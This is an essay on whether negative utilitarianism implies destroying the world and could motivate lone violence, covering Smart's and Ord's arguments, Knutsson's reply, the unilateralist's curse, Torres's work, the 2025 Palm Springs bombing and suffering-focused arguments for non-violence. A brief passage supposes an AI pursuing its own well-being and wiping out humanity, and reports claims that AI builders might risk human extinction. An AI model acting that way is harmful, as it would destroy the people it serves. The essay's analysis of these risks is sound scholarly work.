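# Could negative utilitarian reasoning motivate harmful unilateral action? The concern, the disavowals and the community norms

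## Does negative utilitarianism imply that one should destroy the world?

Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and it gives happiness no weight of its own. Its critics have mostly relied on the world destruction argument. They argue that under the theory, anyone who could kill everybody would have a duty to do so, because the dead do not suffer. For decades this was a debate among philosophers. It later became a more practical concern for some effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and some longtermists, who think the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. They have worried that a person who accepted the theory might act on it, alone and violently. How seriously to take that worry depends in part on whether the theory does imply a duty to destroy the world.

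### The theory and its relatives

Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) gives the definition of negative utilitarianism that most of the debate assumes. An act is right if and only if no other available act results in a smaller sum of negative well-being. Traditional utilitarianism also counts positive well-being, so a right act is one that maximizes positive minus negative well-being.

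Some versions of negative utilitarianism are softer than others. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, an early figure in effective altruism, distinguished four in his 2013 essay "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian". On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. On the threshold version, this is true only of suffering beyond a certain amount, and on the weak version, suffering just counts more than happiness. These versions are not equally exposed to the objection. Suppose a future would contain 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. On a weak version that counts suffering double, the future is worth 300 − 200 = 100 and should go ahead. If suffering counts fourfold, the future is worth −100 and an empty world would be better. On the absolute version, the empty world is better however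 much happiness the future contains.

Negative utilitarianism is one of a family of views, called suffering-focused ethics, that give special priority to preventing suffering. Many people who hold such views are not utilitarians. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* emphasizes this because Ord's stated target was the asymmetry between happiness and suffering, which many philosophers accept while rejecting utilitarianism. One of them is Karl Popper, whose remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* Ord treats as the main origin of the idea. Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure, and he asked for the least avoidable suffering for all. He also listed tolerance and the fight against tyranny among his principles. The world destruction argument does not apply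 to someone with a view like his, who can consider suffering the most urgent concern in ethics and still think it wrong to kill people to reduce it.

### Smart's ruler and Ord's violent means

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius put a form of the argument in 1955, against his own theory, on which goods cannot make up for some evils. The version that stuck came three years later from R. N. Smart, who also gave negative utilitarianism its name. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

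1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. The weapon kills everyone at once and without pain, so using it adds no suffering.
3. If the ruler does not use it, at least some people will suffer before they die of natural causes.
4. So using the weapon leaves less suffering, and the ruler ought to use it.

Smart thought the conclusion plainly wicked and took it as a reason to give up the opening premise. The painless weapon is a stipulation, and nobody will deny that some people now alive will suffer. But the conclusion follows only if using the weapon reduces total suffering, including that of animals and any creatures that come later. H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins pointed out in 1963 that creatures capable of suffering could evolve again. It is fair in a thought experiment to answer this by giving the ruler a weapon that sterilises the planet for good, but each such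 change takes the case further from anything a person could do.

Ord's version does not assume that the destruction is painless. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since the suffering involved would be small next to the suffering of everyday life. If the world produces 10 units of suffering a year and its violent end would cause 500, then after fifty years the destruction will have prevented as much suffering as it caused. Most people would answer that there is something good about humanity continuing to exist, but Ord argues that a strict negative utilitarian cannot give this answer.

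The change matters because violence can fail, unlike Smart's ruler, and a failed attempt adds its own suffering to what would have happened anyway. Ord's conclusion therefore rests on an assumption about success that Smart built into his story. The change also affects how the person who holds the theory is portrayed. Knutsson remarks that phrases like Ord's make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic, which is a different complaint from saying that the theory gives happiness the wrong weight.

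### Better, right, and worth attempting

People who use the argument, and people who fear it, tend to conflate three claims: that an empty world would be better than the future we should expect, that it would be right to bring the empty world about, and that some actual person ought to try. Moving from the first claim to the second requires consequentialism, the doctrine that results alone determine what is right. The third also depends on many facts about what the person can do, how likely it is to work, and what happens if it goes wrong.

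The ethics of human extinction distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People with extinction-preferring views think it would be better if there were no one. That doesn't settle what to think of the process, and nearly all of them condemn any process that involves suffering or kills people against their will. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the view that it is wrong to have children, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop reproducing, but not a "killing-extinction". The nineteenth-century pessimist Philipp Mainländer likewise called on everyone to refuse to have children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for humanity's extermination, but on environmental grounds.

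A strict negative utilitarian can't object to killing in itself, as Benatar can, because Benatar doesn't think suffering is all that matters morally. On the strict theory, a death against someone's will is bad only because of the pain and fear that go with it, and Smart's weapon causes neither. The theory therefore implies that the ruler in Smart's imagined case should kill everyone. A defender can accept this, adopt a less strict version of the theory, or ask whether the critics' own theories have more acceptable implications.

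### Knutsson's reply: the replacement argument

Knutsson takes the last approach, in a paper whose title others tried to have changed. He observes that people who use the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism usually favour some other form of consequentialism, most often traditional utilitarianism. Yet traditional utilitarianism also implies that one should kill everyone if happier beings would take our place. Dale Jamieson described this problem in 1984, but philosophers then largely forgot it while they continued to cite Smart.

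Suppose, for illustration, that the present population and its descendants would have a total welfare of 100. Someone can kill them all and replace them with a population whose total welfare would be 120, but the killing itself reduces welfare by 5. The result is 120 − 5 = 115. This is more than 100, which already includes the welfare the victims would lose, so by this reasoning the killing is right. It remains right as long as the killing itself reduces welfare by less than 20.

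Splitting the totals into happiness and suffering shows where the two theories differ. Suppose the present population's total of 100 is 150 units of happiness minus 50 of suffering, and the new population has 200 units of happiness and 80 of suffering, with the harm of the killing added to the suffering.

| Act | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 150 | 50 | 100 |
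| Kill everyone and replace them | 200 | 85 | 115 |
| Kill everyone, no replacement | 0 | 5 | −5 |

A traditional utilitarian must choose replacement, while a negative utilitarian must choose the empty world. If an empty world is not an option, the negative utilitarian must leave everyone alone, but the traditional utilitarian must still choose replacement. Knutsson uses cases like this to argue against the suggestion that traditional utilitarianism is safer because it recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Each theory recommends killing everyone in some situations where the other forbids it, and nobody has said how to count possible situations.

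Traditional utilitarianism can also favour destroying the world without replacing its inhabitants. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer. Knutsson answers that the sum of future wellbeing need only be negative, however well people fare today. He also thinks sentient life as a whole fares badly, and cites two experts who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Knutsson acknowledges that these ratings are judgement calls, and such wide disagreement makes it hard to draw conclusions from them.

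Knutsson then considers replies that utilitarians of either kind might offer. One is that the killing would not be so terrible. He thinks this reply is stronger for the negative utilitarian, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting an attacker. This is the least persuasive part of the paper. Most of the ruler's victims are neither attacking anyone nor asking to die, and many of them like their lives. Knutsson also believes that positive well-being does not exist, only the absence of problems, and a reader who disagrees will find the ruler's act much worse than he does. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, since it requires only that the two implications be about equally bad.

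Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life. Negative utilitarians have their own practical reasons against violence. Knutsson thinks elimination is roughly as likely to become optimal under negative utilitarianism as under traditional utilitarianism, though he does not claim to have settled this. He also questions the common assumption that killing everyone without replacing them is more realistic than killing and replacing them, because advanced AI is one of the more feasible routes to human extinction and might well fill space with new sentient beings.

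A utilitarian can also say that people get better results by following firm rules, including a rule against killing, than by calculating in each case. Knutsson thinks this reply fails for both theories. Following rules doesn't change the standard of rightness, so killing everyone could still be the right act, even if well-trained people would never do it. And if people should ever calculate, it seems they should do so when everyone's life depends on the choice.

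So a person choosing between the two forms of utilitarianism cannot use the world destruction argument to decide, unless they can show that their own theory handles such cases better. Knutsson expects the same to be true of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. This counts against Ord, who wrote as someone very sympathetic to utilitarianism, but it doesn't make the ruler's act acceptable. Anyone who thinks that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the totals can use both arguments to reject both theories. The two theories also still disagree when no happier beings would replace humanity and the future would contain more happiness than misery. In that case a traditional utilitarian wants humanity to go on, while a strict negative utilitarian thinks an empty world would be better.

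### Happy machines

Some writers now treat happier successors to humanity as a real possibility. In 2016 the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö wrote warmly of humans one day stepping aside for genetically improved beings and then for artificial ones, and pictured a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. He may have had a gradual and peaceful handover in mind. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

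The charge concerns traditional utilitarians' willingness to risk human extinction, which requires far less than a wish to kill anyone. It draws on Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require all of those sacrifices. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper Hendrycks cites, that some digital minds could be such beings. Suppose humanity's future without them is worth 100 and a universe of happy machines is worth a million. A gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching that universe, and extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 1,000, so a utilitarian should take it.

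The figures leave out the option of going slowly. If careful work would reach the same universe half the time, its expected value is 500,000, and haste is a much worse choice. Knutsson had already said in 2019 that traditional utilitarianism plausibly recommends a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum gave Hendrycks similar answers in a thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One wrote that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's well-being, so even someone who wanted machines to replace humans would first have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the intended goals. Another said that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction, and that a utilitarian may doubt whether AIs can be happy.

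The same thread contains the complaint that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern for everyone's welfare because he dislikes where it leads, a method slave owners could also have used. His alternative, set out in *Eigenism* (May 2026), ties moral concern to how similar others are to oneself. That view has awkward implications too. The essay *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* has a subtitle asking whether you matter 360 billion times more than foreign strangers. This argument has the same form as Knutsson's and the same limit, because a flaw in eigenism does not fix utilitarianism.

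The point about alignment is the stronger answer, but not every utilitarian accepts it. A post on the same forum, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, gives a first-pass argument that utilitarians should not care much about technical alignment work. If AIs are conscious, or have preferences that they satisfy, then on a standard total view it matters little in itself whether they share our preferences. One commenter in the thread on Hendrycks made the related point that an AI set to maximise its own well-being might do so very well and wipe out humanity in the process. How much caution a traditional utilitarian owes humanity therefore depends on whether carelessly built AIs would have good lives, which nobody yet knows.

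## How could the belief lead to violence, and has it done so?

A person can think that an empty world would be better and never hurt anyone. Other beliefs have to come in between, and the fullest account of them is by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a suffering-focused organisation whose research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In a set of guidelines on how to write about the far future, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, described three beliefs that they considered dangerous in combination:

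1. **Negative future.** On its present course, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
2. **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** One should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, ignoring common-sense rules and even the views of most other people.
3. **Taking ideas seriously.** One should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally, and look for creative and unconventional ways to pursue them.

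### What each belief adds

Someone who holds only the pessimistic belief has no particular reason to harm anyone. They may think killing is wrong, and may instead decide not to have children or work on reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The belief is also distinct from negative utilitarianism. A strict negative utilitarian holds it automatically, but a traditional utilitarian can also reach it by predicting that misery will outweigh happiness. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive.

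The rule against violence would normally hold a pessimist back, as would the thought that nearly everyone else disagrees and might be right. Someone who acts unilaterally sets both aside and relies on their own estimate, which can easily be wrong. Suppose they believe that an attack has a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 units of suffering and will otherwise add 50. The expected result is 100 − 45 = 55 units prevented, so the attack looks worthwhile. If the true chance is 4%, the expected result is 40 − 48 = −8, so the attack makes things worse on average even by the attacker's own standard.

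People who take ideas seriously act on their conclusions. Many others think that eating meat is wrong but eat it anyway, and the same gap between belief and action makes bad ideas less dangerous. EAF did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously in general, because it regarded this as a core idea of effective altruism. It chose instead to argue against unilateralism and to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

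Pessimism may not deserve so much of the blame. The guidelines give the example of someone who robs a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause. Such a person must be literal-minded and willing to act unilaterally, but need not be pessimistic about the future. Pessimism matters because it would change that person's aim to extinction, which is far worse than robbing a bank.

Even a person who holds all three beliefs will not necessarily cause harm. Vollmer and colleagues say that this depends on the person's other beliefs, which would include whether an attempt could succeed. They say the combination greatly increases the risk, but they give no cases or figures, and they write that they knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression. Their account of how somebody might reason is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

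### Why one person may be enough

EAF's analysis describes a single person, but in a group the chance that somebody acts can be high even if each member is very unlikely to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most of them may see this, but the most optimistic person can still go ahead. For example, in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

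In the model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If each person has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and the errors are independent, then all N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 people and a 1% chance of error each, the probability that at least one acts is about 63%.

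| Chance that each person acts | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The result depends heavily on p, and nobody knows what p is for violence by people with extinction-preferring views. The formula also assumes that people's errors are independent, which fits this subject badly because people in one movement read the same essays and talk to each other. If all hundred people always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone acts would be 1% instead of 63%, but if one person acted, all hundred would. Conversation can also change p, since friends may talk someone out of a bad plan or a forum may encourage them.

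Another difficulty is that the people in the model share a goal and disagree only about how well the step would serve it. Negative utilitarians disagree with other people about what counts as good, so someone who wants an empty world may have made no error of estimation. If ninety-nine people who share your goal think your plan is harmful, you have probably miscalculated, but their opposition is weaker evidence of a mistake if their goals differ from yours. The model's arithmetic for the chance that somebody acts still holds, whatever the reason for acting, but part of the argument for holding back no longer applies.

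The formula also counts only people who can take the step. Nobody is known to be able to end sentient life alone, but many people could injure a few others. So the curse supports worry about local violence much more than worry about extinction.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. They can demand a larger apparent benefit before acting, in case they are the one who has overestimated it. In one worked example, the estimated benefit should exceed 0.54 standard deviations of the error when two people could act, and 1 standard deviation when four could. They can also let the group decide while keeping their own opinion, for instance by acting only if they think a majority would approve.

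That last remedy suits a disagreement about values better than the other two, because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Who gets a vote matters a lot. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions it would affect are against. They think it might be morally better to count everyone affected, but leave the question open. Extinction would affect everyone, so a person who accepted this rule could keep believing that an empty world is better without trying to bring it about.

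Critics object that defying the majority has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to the original paper's concession that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have improved history. That paper's examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with access to them. Its reply is that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection has some force against a general rule of conformity but much less against a rule about killing, since Ellsberg released documents and a mass killing cannot be undone.

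### Who would want to destroy humanity?

In *Agential Risks* (2016), Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, considered what sort of person might act on such a wish. Torres reasoned that anyone who set out to cause extinction would have to want everybody else dead and be willing to die too. This rules out most states and political terrorists, whose goals require some people to survive. The paper describes five kinds of agent who might cause a catastrophe on purpose, and negative utilitarians are not among them. The five are superintelligent AI, people with private grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states.

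Much of the evidence consists of analogies with past attackers. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded, among other things, that people stop having children. Torres says Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone on Earth. That may be right, but it is a guess about what a violent man would have done with far more power. The paper also reports that no notable group had wanted both its own death and everyone else's.

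Four months later, in *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) warned that negative utilitarians could become a threat to human survival as powerful weapons come within reach of small groups and individuals. Torres based this warning on R. N. Smart's 1958 argument and named no negative utilitarian who had attacked anyone or planned to. Torres inferred what adherents might do directly from what the theory implies, without the further beliefs in EAF's analysis.

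Torres adds that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon likely to kill everyone over one that would leave survivors suffering. If so, such people would have had no reason to act before a weapon of that kind existed, and the lack of past cases is only weak evidence of whether they are harmless or dangerous. Torres also imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The world would then almost certainly end within ten years. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, and the 1% is again an assumption.

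Torres developed the framework further in later work. According to *Who shapes global risk*, Torres produced two catalogues in 2018 and used them to call for more concern about people who say they want to destroy humanity, especially as dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorted such people by their aims, separating those who want human extinction from those who want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation or start an apocalyptic war.

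Knutsson pointed out that one list of people who had voiced "omnicidal urges" would leave out anyone who wanted to kill everyone but never said so, as well as anyone whose morality implied that killing everyone would be right.

EAF's statement that it knew of no aggression is reassuring about the typical member of a small community, but it can't rule out a rare exception. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if none of n people has done something, the chance per person could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Suppose a thousand people held suffering-focused views and none had attacked anyone. The chance per person could then be as high as 0.3%, which would make at least one attack among the next thousand such people about 95% likely. The true chance could also be zero.

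### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. All four later left hospital, according to the Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged with helping Palm Springs*. The clinic lost no embryos, because it stored them elsewhere.

According to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), a manifesto attributed to Bartkus called his views "pro-mortalism". It argued that death should come sooner rather than later, and preferably peacefully, to prevent a person's future suffering and the suffering their existence causes others. It expressed hope for the victory of efilism, after which people could begin to sterilise the planet.

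These terms belong to a small online subculture. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) distinguishes them from antinatalism, Benatar's view that having children is wrong. Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, extends the argument to all sentient beings and holds that it would be better for all life to cease. Promortalists add that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner, whether or not they choose to. Bartkus directed readers to efilist videos, an efilist group on Reddit, and material by Adam Lanza, who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Including Lanza's material suggests an interest in violence that arguments about suffering don't explain.

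He may not have acted entirely alone. In June 2025, federal agents arrested a second man, Daniel Park, on a charge of supporting the attack (Department of Justice, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*). *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reported that, according to the authorities, the two had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to procreation. Park died in custody later that month, so no court tested the allegations. If they were true, the case illustrates why it is a poor assumption that people with such views act independently, since two people who might each have done nothing alone found one another.

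Gary Mosher, efilism's best-known promoter, condemned the bombing. He posts on YouTube as Inmendham and reportedly coined the word "efilism". In a video the next day, he described lonely and despondent people with little investment in their own existence as dangerous. Reddit banned the efilism group, which had more than 10,000 members, for breaking its rules against inciting violence. Despite Mosher's condemnation, efilists don't necessarily reject killing in principle. *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, which Torres wrote for Truthdig a month after the attack, quotes a leading advocate who thought almost anything would probably be justified if it ended suffering.

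### Ideology and distress

Investigators attributed the attack to an ideology they described as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. According to the Long Beach Post, the US Attorney in Los Angeles said the authorities believed this was why the clinic became the target.

Bartkus was also in considerable personal distress. He wrote on his website that he had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships and impulsive behaviour, and press accounts say he gave suicide as his main motive. A close friend had died about a month earlier, and the two had reportedly agreed that if one died, the other would soon follow. In a recording that his father said was authentic, Bartkus said he was angry that he existed.

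The two explanations are compatible. A man who already wanted to die may have found in efilism a reason to attack a fertility clinic in particular. Years of reading that life is a harm may also have deepened his wish to die. Nobody can now establish whether the wish to die or the ideology came first, or whether he would have hurt other people without the ideology.

How much the ideas mattered also affects how to classify the attack. The FBI referred to "nihilistic ideations", and Baumgartner places the bombing in a wider pattern of misanthropic violence by people from obscure online communities. But he also reports that the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino doesn't consider efilism a form of nihilism, because it claims a moral duty to end suffering and nihilism denies that such duties exist. On that view, Bartkus is closer to the person EAF worried about than the school shooters in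 Baumgartner's pattern are. He thought life was bad, disregarded what nearly everyone else thought and acted on his beliefs quite literally.

The resemblance is only partial. EAF described someone who calculates expected value, however badly, but the published parts of Bartkus's explanation contain little calculation. His attack injured four people, destroyed no embryos and led to efilists losing their main forum. It is hard to see how anyone trying to minimise suffering could have expected much from it. Torres's negative utilitarian would wait for a weapon that could kill everyone, and so would not have carried out this attack.

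The connection to negative utilitarianism is also less direct than it may look. In Truthdig, Torres interprets efilism as resting on the theory, but quotes nothing from Bartkus to support this. Bartkus does argue for early death in a negative utilitarian way in his manifesto, since he counts the suffering that death prevents and gives no weight to the happiness it takes away. But his complaint that nobody asked his consent to be born is about a wrong done to him, and a negative utilitarian would value consent only as a way of reducing suffering.

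Neither The Intercept nor Baumgartner mentions effective altruism in connection with the attack. Torres, a severe critic of longtermism, had good reason to point out such a link, but treats efilists and longtermists as separate groups and calls longtermists the far greater threat.

The bombing shows that someone who thought life not worth continuing could turn to violence and justify it partly as a way to prevent suffering. Until then, that had been mostly conjecture in this debate, and a single case can't establish how often it happens. Torres puts the number of efilists at perhaps a few hundred, while the banned forum had over 10,000 members, many of whom may only have been curious. One attack among 300 people would suggest a much higher risk than one among 10,000, but we could infer little from either rate about philosophers or effective altruists who hold suffering-focused views and argue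 publicly against violence.

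## Why do suffering-focused authors reject violence and sabotage?

The case against violence from within suffering-focused ethics comes mostly from Brian Tomasik, who coined that term, and Magnus Vinding, a former traditional utilitarian who came to think that reducing extreme suffering matters most. Both write more about cooperation than about violence. They conclude that people who care mainly about suffering will prevent more of it by bargaining with the majority, who care about other things as well, than by fighting them. An attack on that majority would be an extreme form of the conflict they advise against.

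### Living with space colonisation

Tomasik tells people not to fight space colonisation, although he expects it to go badly. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he estimates a chance of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. Settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, and most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. Advanced computers might run simulations detailed enough to feel pain. Humans might also rescue suffering animals on other worlds, but nobody has found any, and we might not bother to help them. The 70% is a personal estimate and doesn't count happiness.

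He nevertheless advises letting others pursue their plans in exchange for safeguards against suffering. Unless others take extreme measures, somebody will keep developing the technology and end up with most of the world's power. People who want to reduce suffering have a tiny chance of getting everything they want through an all-out fight, and a better chance of getting part of it through compromise. If the fight had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering and the compromise had a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it, the compromise would prevent five times as much on average.

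Stopping humanity might not keep space empty, either, because aliens might colonise it instead. Suppose alien colonisation would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonisation from Earth would cause 0.5 if guided by human values, but there is an even chance that it would be guided by something as bad as the aliens. Colonisation from Earth would then cause 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units on average. If humans stayed at home, the average would be P, the chance of alien colonisation. So colonisation from Earth would cause less suffering on average only if P is above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to believe. He still gives the possibility of alien colonisation as a main reason for being unsure whether colonisation would be bad.

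Tomasik also worries that violence would damage the cause's reputation. Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo than it would otherwise have been, and critics of technology get compared to the Unabomber. Most people already care about preventing suffering, but a violent few could turn them against the cause. Tomasik came to this position reluctantly. He at first resisted Carl Shulman's case for cooperating with people who hold other values, but later decided that Shulman was right.

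### Repeated dealings

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) gives his fullest list of reasons. Its main example is two clubs at a university fair that promote rival text editors, and each thinks the other's editor does harm. Each club can help organise the fair or work on its own booth, and its score is its own sign-ups minus half its rival's.

| A club's score | Rival helps organise | Rival works on own booth |
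|---|---|---|
| Club helps organise | 10 | −2.5 |
| Club works on own booth | 20 | 7.5 |

Whatever the rival does, a club scores 10 more by working on its own booth. If both reason this way, each scores 7.5, when both could have scored 10 by helping each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the fair takes place every year, however, a club can stop helping a rival that gave no help, and cooperation becomes worthwhile. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which repeated the dilemma many times, the most successful strategies never defected first.

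The list gives other reasons for the same conclusion. People remember favours and grudges even when they have nothing more to gain, and each breach of a common norm weakens it for everyone. Another reason is moral uncertainty. You would have held other people's values if you had had different genes or a different upbringing, and you may yet come to hold them, so their beliefs are some evidence of what you would think after more reflection.

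Tomasik recommends helping other value systems when this takes little sacrifice, but stopping if their supporters prove uncooperative. If niceness keeps failing, he says, one has to go on the offensive, and his example is Barack Obama's fruitless concessions to Republicans in Congress. He clearly means ordinary politics. But reciprocity alone doesn't limit how far retaliation may go, so the rule against violence needs further support.

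### What a compromise is worth

Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, imagines competing factions that could each achieve 80% of their aims by compromising and far less by fighting. If two factions had equal odds in a winner-takes-all fight, each could expect to achieve 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50% of its aims, which is 30 percentage points less than by compromising. Both can achieve 80% through compromise because they want partly different things.

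*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes how two opposed groups could both gain from compromise. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while animal welfarists would remove wild habitats to end the suffering in them. A deal might eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that ecologists care least about, and keep the large animals and some of everything else. Each side might value this deal at 60, compared with 50 for a fight that either side is equally likely to win.

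A weaker side can also gain from a deal. If the welfarists had only a 20% chance of winning, they should accept any deal worth more than 20 to them, and the ecologists should accept any deal worth more than 80 to them. Tomasik supposes that a deal worth x to the welfarists can be worth up to 100 − x²/100 to the ecologists. Under a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash, the two sides choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, which here gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. People who want an empty world have almost no chance of defeating everyone else, so even a small concession should be worth more to them than a fight.

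Sometimes no such deal is available. One side may offer the other less than the other could expect to gain by fighting, or each may overestimate its own chances. There may also be no way to enforce the agreement, which Tomasik thinks is an especially hard problem in a race to build advanced AI. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and both are indifferent to risk, a guaranteed split is worth no more than a gamble. A side that values each additional unit of resources more than the last will prefer the gamble. For example, if the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, a brain made from half of all matter is worth a quarter as much as one made from all of it, while a 50% chance of getting all the matter is worth half as much.

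Negative utilitarians who prefer extinction can still gain a lot from a deal, because they consider a future with half the suffering half as bad. Someone who has come to want an empty world for its own sake gains nothing from safeguards against suffering, because the world would still be inhabited. Such deals also have few precedents. In 2008 Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debates take some of the money they spend cancelling each other out and give it to a cause they both support, but Tomasik had not heard of any that did so.

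### Would killing people reduce suffering?

In *The harm of death*, Vinding (2015) answers the charge that negative utilitarianism justifies murder. Dying is often extremely painful, and murder rarely makes it less so. A failed attempt can leave the victim permanently disabled, or cause more suffering than a long and very bad life. Friends and families suffer when someone dies, and more so when someone else is to blame. People also depend on each other, so killing them damages the society that might have reduced suffering, and the resulting chaos and violence cause more. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to commit murder, but most of them concern the people left behind and wouldn't apply to Smart's ruler, who would kill everyone.

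Removing only humans would leave the wild animals. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (2021), Vinding criticises David Benatar for counting the animals that people harm while overlooking the wild animals whose births people prevent by taking over their habitat. Tomasik once estimated that a single American birth may prevent about 11 billion insect lives. By that estimate, which is very uncertain, even persuading people to have fewer children could increase suffering for a long time, though Tomasik still expects humanity's effect over cosmic timescales to be bad.

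Tomasik has also told antinatalists that pushing for the elimination of humanity will not work because so many people love life and want to protect their children. Even if 99% of people accepted their argument, the other 1% would keep having children and pass on their outlook. He recommends more achievable goals, such as researching humane ways to slaughter fish.

Someone who believes the stakes are astronomical may think a small chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. Let B be the suffering that a successful attempt would prevent, and C the suffering that a failed one would add. The attempt looks worthwhile if its chance of success is above C/(B + C). If B is a million and C is a thousand, this threshold is about 0.1%.

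But C could be astronomical too. Vinding thinks the most worrying s-risks probably come from conflict and hatred between agents, and that needlessly hostile altruists could make their own values a target for revenge. If C is also a million, the attempt needs better than even odds of success, and no actual plan for ending sentient life comes close to that. But nobody knows how large B and C are, so a person determined to act could always choose figures that favour acting.

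Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that people should put very little trust in their own calculations. People tend to be overconfident, and a slight change in how they weigh the considerations can turn an apparently excellent plan into a terrible one. If most people find a plan too radical, they may have seen a problem that its proposer missed, as in the unilateralist's curse. Even if they are wrong, they will be less willing to cooperate with whoever proposed it. Vinding guesses that humanity's values are about 30 degrees away from the goal of reducing suffering, where 180 degrees would be total opposition, so a movement that repels people could lose more than it could gain.

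He concludes that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence, along with honesty and respect for reasonably just laws. He cites experiments in which people trusted those who follow firm principles more than those who judge each case by its results.

Other parts of the book make this commitment harder to sustain. Vinding's non-violence permits defence against aggressors, and someone who regards meat-eaters as aggressors against animals could use that exception to justify attacking them. Vinding also argues that we should treat the harm we allow much more like the harm we cause. Many people rely on the distinction between the two when they refuse to kill one person to save several. Readers he persuades to give up that distinction have to rely more on his firm principles to rule out such killing.

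### Allowing extinction and causing it

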